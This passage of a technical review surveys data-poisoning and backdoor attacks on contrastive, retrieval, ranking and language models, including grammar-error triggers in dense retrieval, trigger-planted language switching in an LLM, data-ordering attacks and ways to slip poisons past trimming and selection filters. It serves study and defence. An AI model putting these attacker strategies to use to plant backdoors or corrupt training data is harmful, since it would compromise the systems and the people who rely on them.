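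Filtering is difficult partly because web data contain many accidental false pairs. Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust*, cite an estimate that at least 3 per cent of the pairs in Conceptual Captions are unrelated. The 300 pairs in Carlini and Terzis's backdoor would be hard to notice among these some 90,000. Han and colleagues developed a way to make a trained CLIP model unlearn such mismatches. They score each pair by the softmax probability the model assigns to that pairing within the batch, averaged over the two directions of the loss, and treat the lowest-scoring pairs in each batch as mismatched. The score's denominator includes the other items in the batch, so whether a pair is treated as mismatched can depend on which batch it is in.

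## How batch composition changes the strength of a poison

False captions and composite images work through the attraction between true pairs, so the rest of the batch has little effect on them. It affects other poisons more. In one experiment on a search system, attack success ranged from 3 to 60 per cent at the same poisoning rate, depending on which wrong answers the model saw during training.

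### Grammar errors as a trigger

In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) attacked dense retrieval, a search method that compares embeddings instead of keywords. One encoder embeds the question, a second embeds every passage in the collection, and the system returns the passages whose embeddings have the largest dot products with the question's. InfoNCE trains both encoders on pairs of questions and passages that answer them.

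The attacker first adds grammar errors to some of the training questions and to the passages that answer them. Each passage still answers its question, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. During training, the model can lower the loss on these pairs by placing questions with errors close to passages with errors. The attacker then plants passages with errors in the collection that the finished system searches. A question with a grammar error should now return a planted passage, whatever the passage's subject, while a correctly written question gets normal results. In one case, the question "Who was Jessica Simpsons marry to?" returned a passage about a DVD commentary.

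Long and colleagues used 27 types of error, with frequencies taken from a collection of students' essays. They poisoned 20 per cent of the training pairs and planted 10,000 passages (0.048 per cent) among 21 million from Wikipedia. They counted an attack as successful if at least one planted passage appeared in the top five results.

With a standard mix of negatives, success rates on five question sets rose with the size of the training set, from 8.8 per cent with 1,100 questions to 52.2 per cent with 70,100. The expected number of poisons per batch was the same in every case, so the total number of poisoned pairs may matter here, as it did for CLIP, although the question sets also differ in style. Accuracy on correctly written questions stayed within 1.2 percentage points of a clean model's. A language model's likelihood scores did not separate the planted passages from ordinary ones. In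 a smaller test, having ChatGPT paraphrase each question before the search removed the trigger and cut success from 6.6 to 0.1 per cent.

### The same poison with different negatives

Long and colleagues then varied the negatives on WebQuestions, a dataset of about 2,400 training and 2,000 test questions. Some negatives were the passages for other questions in the batch. Others were hard negatives from BM25, a keyword-based ranking method, which picked passages that resembled the question but didn't contain the answer. In two settings, they also removed poisoned passages from the negatives. The table gives percentages for the top five results.

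| Negatives for each question | Attack success, questions with errors | Attack success, correct questions | Accuracy, correct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 in-batch | 3.45 | 0.10 | 51.13 |
| 127 in-batch, poisons excluded | 8.42 | 1.03 | 46.41 |
| 127 in-batch, 128 hard | 12.50 | 0.30 | 59.74 |
| 63 in-batch, 64 hard | 10.33 | 0.25 | 60.93 |
| 63 in-batch, 64 hard, poisons excluded | 50.10 | 7.19 | 57.97 |
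| 128 hard only | 59.94 | 14.47 | 60.24 |

Long and colleagues attribute the differences to self-repulsion, in which poisoned examples in the same batch push one another away. Suppose a batch contains two poisoned question-passage pairs. The loss pulls question 1 towards passage 1, which teaches the model to match errors with errors. It also pushes question 1 away from passage 2, which has errors too but answers a different question. This push works against the attacker, who wants the finished system to match an ungrammatical question with an unrelated ungrammatical passage. BM25 negatives come mostly from clean text, so they cause little self-repulsion.

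The table supports that account. Excluding poisons from the negatives multiplied attack success by 2.4 when all the negatives came from the batch, and by 4.9 when half were hard negatives. But self-repulsion can't explain the whole rise, because hard negatives strengthen the attack even when no poison serves as a negative. Switching from 127 in-batch negatives to a mix that was half hard negatives multiplied success by 3.0 with poisons among the negatives, and by 6.0 without them.

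The gradient suggests a reason. Suppose the model adds a bonus m to the scaled similarity between any question with errors and any passage with errors. A larger m means a stronger backdoor. For a poisoned question, the slope of InfoNCE with respect to m is the total probability on all passages with errors, minus one, which gives

∂L/∂m = −(total probability on the clean negatives)

The model learns the backdoor because errors help it to tell the right passage from clean wrong ones. If all similarities start out equal, clean negatives have 79 per cent of the probability when a fifth of the 127 in-batch negatives are poisons, and 99 per cent when the poisons are excluded. Excluding them therefore strengthens the initial pull towards the backdoor by only a quarter. The effect of exclusion grows later, since a larger m also moves probability onto any poisoned negatives. Random wrong passages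 soon become easy to reject by subject, and the pull shrinks along with the probability on them. Hard negatives, which share the question's keywords, keep more of the probability, so errors remain useful for picking out the right passage.

### Other explanations for the result

Excluding poisoned passages from the negatives may have removed a second restraint on the attack. Clean questions normally have poisoned passages among their negatives, which teaches the model that errors don't make a passage relevant. Long and colleagues describe removing all the poisoned samples from the negative set. If they did so for clean questions too, passages with errors appeared only as right answers.

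Suppose the model instead gives passages with errors a bonus b for every question, with or without errors. With equal starting similarities and only in-batch negatives, the average slope of the loss with respect to b is zero, because poisoned questions push b up exactly as much as clean ones push it down. The slope is −0.10 in both mixed settings. It is about −0.20 with no poisons among the negatives, so training favours passages with errors for all questions. Attack success on correct questions follows roughly this order. It was 0.10 per cent with in-batch negatives alone, 0.25 to 0.30 per cent in the mixed settings, and 7.19 and 14.47 per cent in the two settings that had hard negatives and no poisoned ones. The setting with 127 in-batch negatives and poisons excluded is an exception, at 1.03 per cent, perhaps because its negatives soon became too easy.

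However, a general preference for bad grammar explains only part of the attack's success. Questions with errors returned a planted passage more often than correct questions did, by 10.1 points in the half-and-half mix and by 42.9 points when poisons were excluded from that mix. The attack is also easier to notice when more correct questions return planted passages, as about one in seven did with hard negatives only.

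The number of negatives changed too. Excluding a fifth of the in-batch passages leaves about 102 of 127 negatives in one setting and about 114 of 127 in the other. Lee and colleagues proved that the push on each negative is stronger on average when there are fewer negatives, but losing a tenth of them seems too small a change to explain a fivefold rise in attack success. A cleaner test would replace each excluded poison with an equally hard clean passage, and only for the poisoned questions.

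The exact figures are also uncertain. Long and colleagues give one result per setting, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Some questions with errors would also retrieve planted passages without any backdoor. When they repeated the attack on Contriever, another retrieval model, the clean version retrieved them for 1.56 per cent of such questions and the backdoored version for 8.86 per cent. The rise from 10 to 50 per cent is much too large for either problem to explain, but the difference between 3.45 and 8.42 per cent is less certain.

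### How often poisons share a batch

Self-repulsion requires at least two poisons in the same batch. If a dataset of N examples contains M poisons and each batch is a random set of B examples, a poison shares its batch with an average of

(B − 1)(M − 1)/(N − 1)

other poisons. Unless M is very small, this is about B − 1 times the poisoning rate. The next table compares the retrieval experiment with two of the attacks on CLIP from *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. Carlini and Terzis used batches of 1,024 there, while OpenAI used 32,768 for CLIP itself.

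| Poisoned data | Batch size | Other poisons in the batch, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent of pairs | 128 | 25.4 | nearly 100% |
| 300 pairs in 3 million (0.01 per cent) | 1,024 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 300 pairs in 3 million (0.01 per cent) | 32,768 | 3.3 | 96% |
| 3 pairs in 3 million | 1,024 | 0.0007 | 0.07% |
| 3 pairs in 3 million | 32,768 | 0.02 | 2% |

An attack with three poisons has almost no self-repulsion at either batch size, but at a poisoning rate of 0.01 per cent, batch size matters. A poison in the backdoor experiment on CLIP was alone in its batch nine times out of ten, whereas in a batch of OpenAI's size it would almost always be with other poisons. The experiment therefore tested the attack under conditions somewhat more favourable to the attacker.

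Company alone doesn't make the repulsion strong, since three poisons among 32,767 negatives start with a tiny share of the push. Let ε be the share of poisons among the negatives, and let a be the amount by which a poisoned item's scaled similarity to a fellow poison exceeds its similarity to a typical clean negative. The softmax then gives the other poisons this share of the total push:

εeᵃ / (εeᵃ + 1 − ε)

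The share reaches one half when a = ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.4 at a poisoning rate of 20 per cent and 9.2 at 0.01 per cent. Raw similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and reaching a = 9.2 takes a difference of 0.64 at a temperature of 0.07, but only 0.09 at a temperature of 0.01. At low poisoning rates, self-repulsion should therefore set in late, after the model has begun to learn the backdoor and if its temperature has fallen. It would then limit the backdoor's strength without preventing it from forming.

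Clean data can also push a patched image away from the attacker's chosen class. If that class is basketball and one caption in a thousand mentions it, a batch of 32,768 contains about 33 clean captions that have this effect, outnumbering the other poisons ten to one. An attacker who chooses a rare class faces less repulsion from clean data because fewer clean captions mention it.

Packing many poisons into one batch can also weaken an attack without any repulsion. Souly, Rando and colleagues studied language models, whose training loss decomposes over documents (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisons made up 10, 25 or 50 per cent of each poisoned batch, and every batch, every second batch or every fifth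 batch was poisoned. Success depended mostly on the total number of poisons seen, but at the higher densities the model needed more, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate gradient steps. Any test of self-repulsion therefore needs a control with a decomposable loss, to distinguish this effect from coupling.

The choice of poisons can matter as much as their number. In *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (2024), an attack on SimCLR succeeded 1.17 per cent of the time on ImageNet-100 with the trigger on random images, and 74.46 per cent with the trigger on images chosen by a rule with a positive and a negative term. Either term alone gave less than 4 per cent. A fair comparison of batches must therefore use the same poisons throughout.

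### Hard-negative mining as an attack surface

Engineers choose negatives to improve search quality. In the WebQuestions experiment, the best choice for accuracy was to add hard negatives, which raised accuracy on correct questions from about 51 to 60 per cent but also made the backdoor about three times as effective. The attacker did not need to control this choice or know about it.

Filters for false negatives might increase the risk further. Wischounig and colleagues describe many such filters, which drop a negative if it is probably a correct answer and can improve search considerably. *RzenEmbed* (2025) leaves a negative out of the denominator when its similarity to the true answer exceeds a fixed threshold. *MedHEB* (2026), which searches medical text, leaves out a negative when it scores higher than the true answer by more than a set margin. Two poisoned passages on different subjects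 would probably pass both filters at the start of training. But once a backdoor forms, passages with errors move closer together and score higher for questions with errors. The filters could then remove the negatives that hold the backdoor back, much as Long and colleagues did by hand when they excluded poisons. This follows from the filters' formulas and is not an experimental result.

Mining negatives with the current model, as ANCE does, could have the opposite effect. If the planted passages are already in the collection during training, a backdoor that begins to work will rank them at the top for poisoned questions, and mining will select them as negatives. BM25 negatives are chosen once, by keyword, so they don't change as the backdoor develops. Whether dynamic mining helps or harms therefore depends on when the planted passages are added. In the grammar attack, they were added after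 training.

*RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses poisoned passages as negatives. It uses a language model to rewrite correct passages with false facts, contradictions or faulty reasoning, then trains a retriever to rank each original above its rewrite. It uses a triplet loss instead of InfoNCE so that training compares each poison directly with the passage it imitates, without random passages from the batch. With 10 per cent of the test collection poisoned, attacks still succeeded 7.2 per cent of the time. A second filter, which checks how the system's answer changes when each passage is left out, reduced this to zero. The poisons in this test were false statements, not triggers, so the result is only indirect evidence of how well such training would work against a backdoor.

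Some newer methods generate hard negatives from the contents of the batch. *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes the 256 captions in the batch most similar to an image and makes 64 artificial negatives from their embeddings, by blending two captions or adding noise to one. This raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 10.1 to 11.0 per cent at a fixed temperature. If another poison's caption is among the 256, it contributes to an average of 0.375 artificial negatives, besides being a negative itself. The method would therefore slightly strengthen self-repulsion when poisons share a batch, but would add none when a poison is alone in its batch.

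An attacker may also be able to influence batches from outside the training program. The program in *MedHEB* packs texts into batches so that the number of texts multiplied by the length of the longest stays under a limit. A long text therefore leaves room for fewer other texts, and texts of similar length probably tend to end up in the same batch. An attacker who knew this could vary the length of the poisons to spread them across different batches.

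### Changing only the order of the data

An attacker inside the training system could control batches directly. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who cannot alter the dataset, add to it or inspect it in advance, but who controls the order in which examples reach the model. Malicious code in the operating system, the disk, the storage manager or the sampling software could provide this control. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, assumes that batches are random, and developers rarely check this.

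The attack needs no access to the model. During the first epoch (one pass over the data), the attacker lets training proceed normally, records the examples and trains a small stand-in model on them. From then on, the attacker orders the data by the stand-in's loss, from low to high, from high to low, or alternating between the two ends of the sorted list. Batch reordering changes the order of whole batches but not their contents. Batch reshuffling reorders individual examples, so the attacker also controls which ones share a batch. Each example still appears once per epoch.

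Shumailov and colleagues tested both attacks on two sets of small photographs and on AG News, a set of news articles used for classification by topic. The table gives test accuracy in per cent at a batch size of 32, with the range across four ways of sorting.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| Reordering whole batches | 78.2–79.7 | 51.5–54.0 | 90.4–91.8 |
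| Reshuffling examples | 26.1–31.0 | 18.0–31.4 | 56.5–89.2 |

The reshuffling figures for photographs overstate how well the trained model performed. They come from the first epoch, before the attack began, and in almost all later epochs the model did little better than chance. Even a single epoch of reordering, at epoch 10, left accuracy 3 per cent lower at epoch 100.

The evidence for reordering is weaker than it looks, because much of the damage may have come from repeating the same random crops and rotations every epoch. These normally vary between epochs, but the attacker had frozen them. With frozen crops, the model reached over 99 per cent accuracy on its training data but only about 79 per cent on new images, a typical sign of overfitting. When the attacker drew new random batches each epoch and sorted those, the crops and rotations varied again, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between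 89.4 and 90.3 per cent, almost the same as without an attack. Reshuffling with fresh draws still reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to between 10.6 and 35.2 per cent.

The researchers also planted backdoors using only clean images. They computed the gradient that a batch with a trigger would produce, sampled 300 random batches of ordinary images, and trained on the one whose gradient was closest. When the attacker had access to the model and used batches of 32 and a flag-like trigger, the model assigned 91 per cent of triggered images to the target class, compared with more than 99 per cent for ordinary poisoning and about 10 per cent by chance. Using a stand-in model reduced the best result to 68 per cent. A trigger of nine white lines reached only 34 per cent even with full access, although both triggers affected 30 per cent of the image. Because the attacker repeats some examples and leaves out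 others, this attack changes the effective content of the dataset as well as its order.

### Why regrouping matters more for a coupled loss

To see what order can do, consider an epoch of K batches with losses L₁, …, L_K and a small step size η. Each step moves the parameters slightly, so the next batch's gradient is computed at a slightly different point. A Taylor expansion around the starting parameters θ₁ gives

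θ_{K+1} ≈ θ₁ − η Σₖ ∇Lₖ(θ₁) + η² Σₖ Σ_{l<k} ∇²Lₖ(θ₁) ∇Lₗ(θ₁)

The η term sums all the gradients as they were at the start, so batch order doesn't affect it, but the η² term depends on which batches came earlier. Shumailov and colleagues show that sorting can enlarge the η² term if gradients vary enough between batches. Averaging 32 random examples makes a batch's gradient about 5.7 times less variable than a single example's, but sorting groups similar examples together, so much of this reduction is lost. Shumailov and colleagues use this to explain why reshuffling does more harm than reordering.

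With a decomposable loss, regrouping the examples doesn't change the first-order sum either. Each batch loss is an average of separate terms, so

Σₖ ∇Lₖ(θ₁) = (1/B) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(θ₁; zᵢ)

and the right-hand side makes no reference to batches. The attacker has to work through the second-order term and those beyond it. That is still a lot of power in practice. At a batch size of 32, an epoch on CIFAR-100 has about 1,560 steps, and with the step size of 0.1 used there the parameters move too far for the higher terms to be negligible. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) analyses simpler problems, in which two sets of parameters pursue opposite goals. Under adversarial reshuffling, its methods still converge, with an error that eventually shrinks roughly as one over the square of the number of epochs. This suggests that order alone slows training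 on well-behaved problems, whereas it can wreck a deep network.

With a coupled loss, regrouping changes the first-order sum itself. For InfoNCE, the epoch's total gradient contains the term (1/τ)pᵢⱼ∇sᵢⱼ only if examples i and j are in the same batch. Separating them also changes the probabilities on the remaining candidates.

Suppose two poisoned question–passage pairs and two clean ones are trained in batches of two. Every question has a scaled similarity of 2 to its own passage. A poisoned question has a similarity of 1 to the other poisoned passage, because the two passages share errors, and all other similarities are 0. If the two poisoned pairs share a batch, each poisoned question is pulled towards its own passage with a weight of −0.269 and pushed away from the other with a weight of +0.269. Both passages have errors, so these weights cancel and the slope of the loss with respect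 to the backdoor bonus m is zero. If each poisoned pair shares a batch with a clean pair instead, each poisoned question contributes a slope of −0.119, for a total of −0.238. With the same four pairs and the same starting model, training therefore has a first-order effect on the backdoor only when the poisoned pairs are in separate batches.

An attacker who controls the grouping would thus put poisons in separate batches and surround them with clean items, preferably hard ones. Even without poisons, the attacker could keep two similar items, such as passages about two companies with nearly the same name, in different batches so that the loss never pushes them apart directly. Lee and colleagues' result on fixed batches suggests that such items would end up closer together than items that shared a batch. The attacker could also put two chosen items in the same batch in every epoch. In honest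 training on 400 million pairs with batches of 32,768, two given pairs would share a batch only about once in 12,000 epochs.

Reordering whole batches, by contrast, leaves the first-order sum unchanged for InfoNCE too, as long as all negatives come from the current batch. MoCo is an exception because its queue supplies negatives from earlier batches, so batch order determines which images serve as each other's negatives.

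### Evidence on coupled losses

Nobody appears to have published a test of an ordering or grouping attack on a contrastive or ranking loss. Shumailov and colleagues used losses that average over examples, but their image models were ResNets, which normally include batch normalisation, so reshuffling also changed the statistics used to rescale each example. This coupling between examples may have caused some of the extra harm from reshuffling. The AG News model was a simple one made of averaged word embeddings and fully connected layers. If it had no batch normalisation, the coupling can't explain its drop to 56.5 per cent.

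In *On the Training Instability of Shuffling SGD with Batch Normalization*, Wu, Yun and Sra (2023) study this kind of coupling without an attacker. They compare reshuffling the data every epoch with shuffling it once and keeping the same batches throughout. They prove that, for a linear network with batch normalisation, a single shuffle leads to the optimum of a distorted objective that depends on the shuffle. In their experiments, deeper linear networks often diverged with a single shuffle, and ResNet-18 trained more slowly than with reshuffling. These shuffles were random, so a malicious one could presumably do more harm.

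For contrastive losses, the closest evidence is theoretical. *Mini-Batch Optimization of Contrastive Loss* proves that, in the cases it covers, training on every possible batch has the same optimum as training on the whole dataset at once. With batches of two, leaving out even one possible batch moves the optimum. The proof treats the embeddings as free vectors with at least N − 1 dimensions for N examples, conditions far from those in CLIP. Still, it shows that a persistent choice of grouping can change where training ends up, as well as the route it takes. The paper also selects high-loss batches by clustering examples that are hard to tell apart, and reports better retrieval than with random batches on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Grouping can thus noticeably improve a contrastive model, but how much an attacker could harm one this way is unknown.

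An attacker would lose this control if every epoch used fresh, truly random batches. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness in their batches came from. This would require evidence from the training run, such as logs of batch composition.

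## Poisoning losses that sort or rank examples

When a loss sorts its batch, you can't tell which examples changed the model from a log of which examples were in each batch. A trimmed loss uses only the examples with the lowest losses, and a top-k loss uses only those with the highest, so an example can enter the selected set only by replacing another.

### Six losses and a cutoff

Take six clean examples, A to F, with losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.5 and 2.4, and a trimmed loss that keeps the lowest four. The update uses the average gradient of A, B, C and D. Suppose an attacker replaces F, which training ignored anyway, with a poison whose loss is 0.4. The poison takes third place and D drops out. Writing g for an example's gradient, the average changes by

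(g_poison − g_D)/4

If training averaged over all six examples, the same replacement would change the average by (g_poison − g_F)/6, and D would still contribute to it. Under trimming, a poison with a loss of 2.0 would change nothing, because it would be excluded, as F was.

Losing the displaced example, D, can affect the update more than adding the poison does. In the usual classification loss, the slope with respect to the score of an example's labelled class has size 1 − e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the example's loss. This is 0.33 for the poison and 0.59 for D. A poison must have a lower loss than D to displace it, so by this measure removing D always takes more from the update than the poison adds. D is also the hardest example that training had kept, and it may be unusual but correct.

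A top-k loss with k = 2 would train only on E and F, which have the two highest losses. It would exclude a poison with a loss of 0.4. If a poison with a loss of 3.0 replaced A in the batch, it would displace E from the top two and supply half the update.

### When trimming works

*Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) is the best-known use of trimming against poisons. Finding the best subset and the best parameters together is intractable in general, even for linear regression, so the method alternates between selecting a fixed share of the whole dataset with the lowest current losses and retraining on that subset. For linear models, Shen and Sanghavi prove that each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters, apart from some noise, as long as enough of the data are clean and the method keeps less than the clean share.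 The proof allows arbitrary errors in the outputs but none in the inputs, so it doesn't cover an attacker who designs both.

In a backdoor test on CIFAR-10, 250 images from other classes were given a small watermark and the target class's label. Ordinary training gave attack success rates between 96.3 and 98.1 per cent in four trials. Keeping only the 98 per cent of the data with the lowest losses reduced those rates to between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most half a percentage point. The method discarded about 1,000 images to remove the 250 poisons. It worked only because training stopped early in the first four rounds, before the network had fitted the poisons and lowered their losses.

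In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) observed the opposite pattern. They poisoned 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, and the average loss always fell faster on the poisons than on the clean images. For six of the attacks, the average loss on the poisons was almost zero after two epochs. A trigger that always appears with the same label is easier to learn than the varied appearance of a real class. A trimmed loss would have kept most of these poisons and discarded difficult clean images.

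The number of poisons probably explains much of the disagreement. Shen and Sanghavi's 250 images were about 0.5 per cent of the data, a twentieth of the share in the other experiment, and Yige Li and colleagues found that the loss on poisons fell faster at higher poisoning rates. Trimming can also reinforce whichever pattern appears first. Further training lowers the losses of kept examples and keeps them below the cutoff, while discarded examples get no training. Nobody appears to have measured the poisoning rate at which poisons change from hard to easy.

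Discarding the easiest examples instead doesn't reliably prevent poisoning, because some poisons still have high losses, some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisons, and many clean examples also become easy after about 20 epochs. Li and colleagues therefore try to keep each example's loss from settling below 0.5 early in training, but the losses of poisons fall below that level more readily than those of clean images. They then isolate the 1 per cent of examples with the lowest losses and train the model to do worse on them. This cut the average success rate of ten attacks from 97.7 to 7.7 per cent.

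### Poisons designed to have low loss

An attacker who knows about the filter can design poisons to pass it, rather than rely on their being easy to learn. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) did this for five filters. One of these trains a model on all the data and discards the examples with the highest losses. The others measure how far an example lies from its class average, its nearest neighbours or the main directions of variation. The attacker could add poisons equal to at most 3 per cent of the clean data, and each filter removed 5 per cent of each class.

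Two ideas made the attacks work. The first was to concentrate the poisons in a few places. Fitting one then fits them all, which makes the model more likely to learn them and lowers their losses. Koh and colleagues prove that, for two common types of linear classifier, two distinct points, one per class, can achieve anything that a larger variety of poisons can. The second was to start from "decoy parameters", a model with high test error but low training error. The attacker then looks for poisons that would make training produce this model, and can require them to have low loss under it. The filter measures loss with a model that has already learned from the poisons, so it does not flag them as errors.

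The attacks raised a spam classifier's error from 3 to 24 per cent and a film-review classifier's from 12 to 29 per cent, whichever of the five filters the defender used. One of the attacks barely affected a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. The loss filter helped a little on the spam data, because word counts must be whole numbers and rounding them sometimes raised a poisoned example's loss.

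These results show that low loss is not evidence that an example is harmless, but they come from linear models and an attacker who knew the clean data, the test set and the training method. The loss filter also ran only once, whereas Shen and Sanghavi select examples repeatedly. Koh and colleagues note that they didn't consider poisons placed to make the filter discard especially useful clean examples. Such an attack would exploit displacement, and it seems nobody has published a test of it on a trimmed loss.

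*Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), which introduced a trimmed loss called TRIM for poisoned regression, acknowledges that some poisons may survive the trimming. It argues that these must lie close to legitimate points and so do little harm. Koh and colleagues' results make that argument doubtful for classification, where many coordinated poisons with low individual losses did a lot of harm.

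Trimming also requires an estimate of how much data to discard. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) found that TRIM left poisons in the data when the estimate was too low, but warns against deliberately overestimating. Shen and Sanghavi's results show that discarding too much can lower accuracy. On a small set of handwritten digits with only 30 per cent correct labels, keeping 25 per cent of the data gave 84.5 per cent accuracy. Keeping 15 per cent gave 68.0 per cent, below the 80.9 per cent from ordinary training on all the data.

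### How far selection can concentrate poison

A simple identity explains why top-k selection can do more damage than trimming. Suppose a rule keeps a share b of the data and a share S of the poisons. It then multiplies the concentration of poison by

E = S/b

S can't exceed 1, so E can't exceed 1/b. A trimmed loss that keeps 98 per cent of the data can raise the concentration of poison by at most 2 per cent, so its main risk is failing to remove the poisons. A rule that keeps only the top 15 per cent can multiply their concentration by up to 6.67.

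*Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula to study programs that choose training data for language models. These programs score each instruction and answer for quality or difficulty and keep the highest scorers. An attacker who supplies data writes several versions of each harmful record, scores them with a copy of the program and submits the highest-scoring one. A program called IFD multiplied the concentration of one type of poison by 1.21 without this step and by 6.07 with it. In the second case, the trained model refused 94 per cent of harmless test requests, compared with none before the attack.

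The harm depended on both the selection program and the type of poison. IFD selected none of the records that taught insecure code, while DEITA multiplied their concentration by 6.67. If DEITA kept 15 per cent of the data, the cutoff that Ren and colleagues plot, it selected all of these poisons. Their defence flags suppliers whose records the program selects suspiciously often, and keeps only records that two dissimilar programs both rank highly. It reduced the concentration of the insecure-code poisons to zero. In these tests, the programs selected records once, before training, so the ranks couldn't change as the model learned, whereas in a top-k loss they would.

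### Losses that favour hard examples

Developers often choose to train on hard examples to protect groups that are rare in the data. A model can have high average accuracy and still fail on most members of a small group. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the loss under the worst mix of data within some distance of the real one. In its simplest form, conditional value at risk (CVaR), this is the average loss over the worst share α of examples:

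CVaR = min over η of { η + (1/α)·average of max(0, ℓ − η) }

At the minimum, η is the loss cutoff. Examples with losses above it count 1/α times as much as usual, and those below it don't count. With α = 0.1, a group of mislabelled examples that makes up 1 per cent of the data can supply 10 per cent of the gradient's weight. Another form, χ²-DRO, gives examples more weight the further their losses are above the cutoff, so extreme outliers count even more.

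In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed how sensitive these losses are to bad labels. They first removed 1,000 hard examples from COMPAS, a set of 5,049 criminal records used to predict reoffending, and both forms of DRO became stable. This alone doesn't prove that outliers caused the instability, since the removed examples were the ones DRO concentrates on. But when they flipped 20 per cent of the remaining labels at random, both forms became much less accurate and less stable, while ordinary training hardly changed.

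Their remedy, DORO, sorts each batch by loss, drops a share ε with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. The table gives percentage accuracy on the worst-off group for two large datasets, CelebA (photographs of faces) and CivilComments (online comments).

| Training method | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average loss | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 72.2 | 68.0 |
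| χ²-DRO | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| χ²-DRO with DORO | 68.3 | 67.2 |

The improvements for χ²-DRO are small compared with the uncertainty in these figures, which is about 1.5 to 3 percentage points. Runtian Zhai and colleagues also chose the best version of each model using group labels, which developers often don't have. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticises DORO for using an algorithm that isn't guaranteed to converge and can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data.

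The outliers in these tests were errors, not attacks. An attacker could aim for losses just below the ones that DORO drops, where an example gets the full weight of 1/α. Random batching also lets some poisons past DORO. Suppose 0.5 per cent of the data are poisons with the highest losses, and DORO drops the worst 0.5 per cent (ε = 0.005) of a batch of 200, which is one example. About 26 per cent of batches would contain two or more poisons, and the second would be among the examples that CVaR emphasises. DORO rounds down the number of examples it drops, so with the same ε it would drop none from a batch of fewer than 200.

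Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested hard-example training on deliberately poisoned data. In one method, Just Train Twice, a second model trains on extra copies of the examples that a first model gets wrong. With 1 per cent of CelebA poisoned, the method selected 99.9 per cent of the poisons for copying, along with 96.7 per cent of the smallest group and 9.8 per cent of the large groups. The backdoor then succeeded 97.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers left the poisons in the data but prevented the method from copying them, it succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time. On Waterbirds, a smaller set of bird photographs, the backdoor succeeded 20.4 per cent of the time when the method could copy the poisons and 0.5 per cent when it could not.

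They also prove that, under certain assumptions, poisons made by flipping the labels of the best-learned group are very likely to have higher losses than examples from any legitimate group. A threshold low enough to include the minority would then also include the poisons. Conversely, defences that remove outliers can remove legitimate examples along with the poisons. One such method stopped the same backdoor on a tenth of CelebA, but it left accuracy on the worst-off group at 40.5 per cent, compared with 54.8 when the researchers protected that group from removal.

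Examples can also be ranked by the model's uncertainty instead of its loss. Active learning often does this to select which examples people should label next. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the poisoned selection rate, which measures how much of the poison is selected, was about 81 per cent late in one such run on CIFAR-10. Random selection gave rates between about 1 and 12 per cent.

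Just Train Twice and active learning both select examples between rounds of training. They show that preferring hard examples can amplify poisons, but not how much a loss that sorts within each batch would amplify them.

### An inserted item in a ranked list

Ranking losses don't have to discard anything to couple their examples. Let pⱼ(i) be the probability that ListMLE's softmax gives item i at step j, among the items not yet placed. The slope of the loss with respect to the score of an item in rank r is

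−1 + p₁(i) + p₂(i) + … + pᵣ(i)

A training update raises an item's score if the derivative of the loss with respect to that score is negative, and lowers it if the derivative is positive. An item inserted at rank m joins the denominator of every earlier ranking step. This makes the correct choices at those steps less probable and strengthens the push to raise the scores of the items ranked above it. The inserted item also adds its own ranking step, which pushes down the score of every item ranked below it.

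Suppose an unpoisoned list ranks three pages in the order A, B, C, and an attacker inserts a fourth page, X. All four pages currently have a score of 0. The table gives the slopes.

| Page | No insertion | X first | X second | X last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.67 | −0.42 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| B | −0.17 | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.42 |
| C | +0.83 | +1.08 | +1.08 | +0.08 |
| X | – | −0.75 | −0.42 | +1.08 |

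Putting X first or second changes the direction B moves, although the attacker changed neither B's content nor its place relative to A and C. An attacker could therefore lower a competitor's page by inserting other pages above it.

The size of the effect depends on the inserted page's current score. If X has a score of 2 and the attacker puts it last, the slopes become −0.90 for A, −0.80 for B and −0.68 for C. Training lowers X's score sharply and raises the other three scores almost equally. The difference between the slopes of A and C falls from 1.50 to 0.23, so at this step the model learns much less about the order of the honest pages.

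Some versions of the loss give more weight to the top of the list. *Relative Depth Estimation as a Ranking Problem* (2020) ranks points in an image by distance and multiplies each step of the loss by a factor that shrinks further down the list. Inserting an example near the top would also reduce the weight of every step below it. These effects follow from the formulas, but measuring them after a full training run is harder and requires influence estimation.

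### Poisoned clicks and preferences

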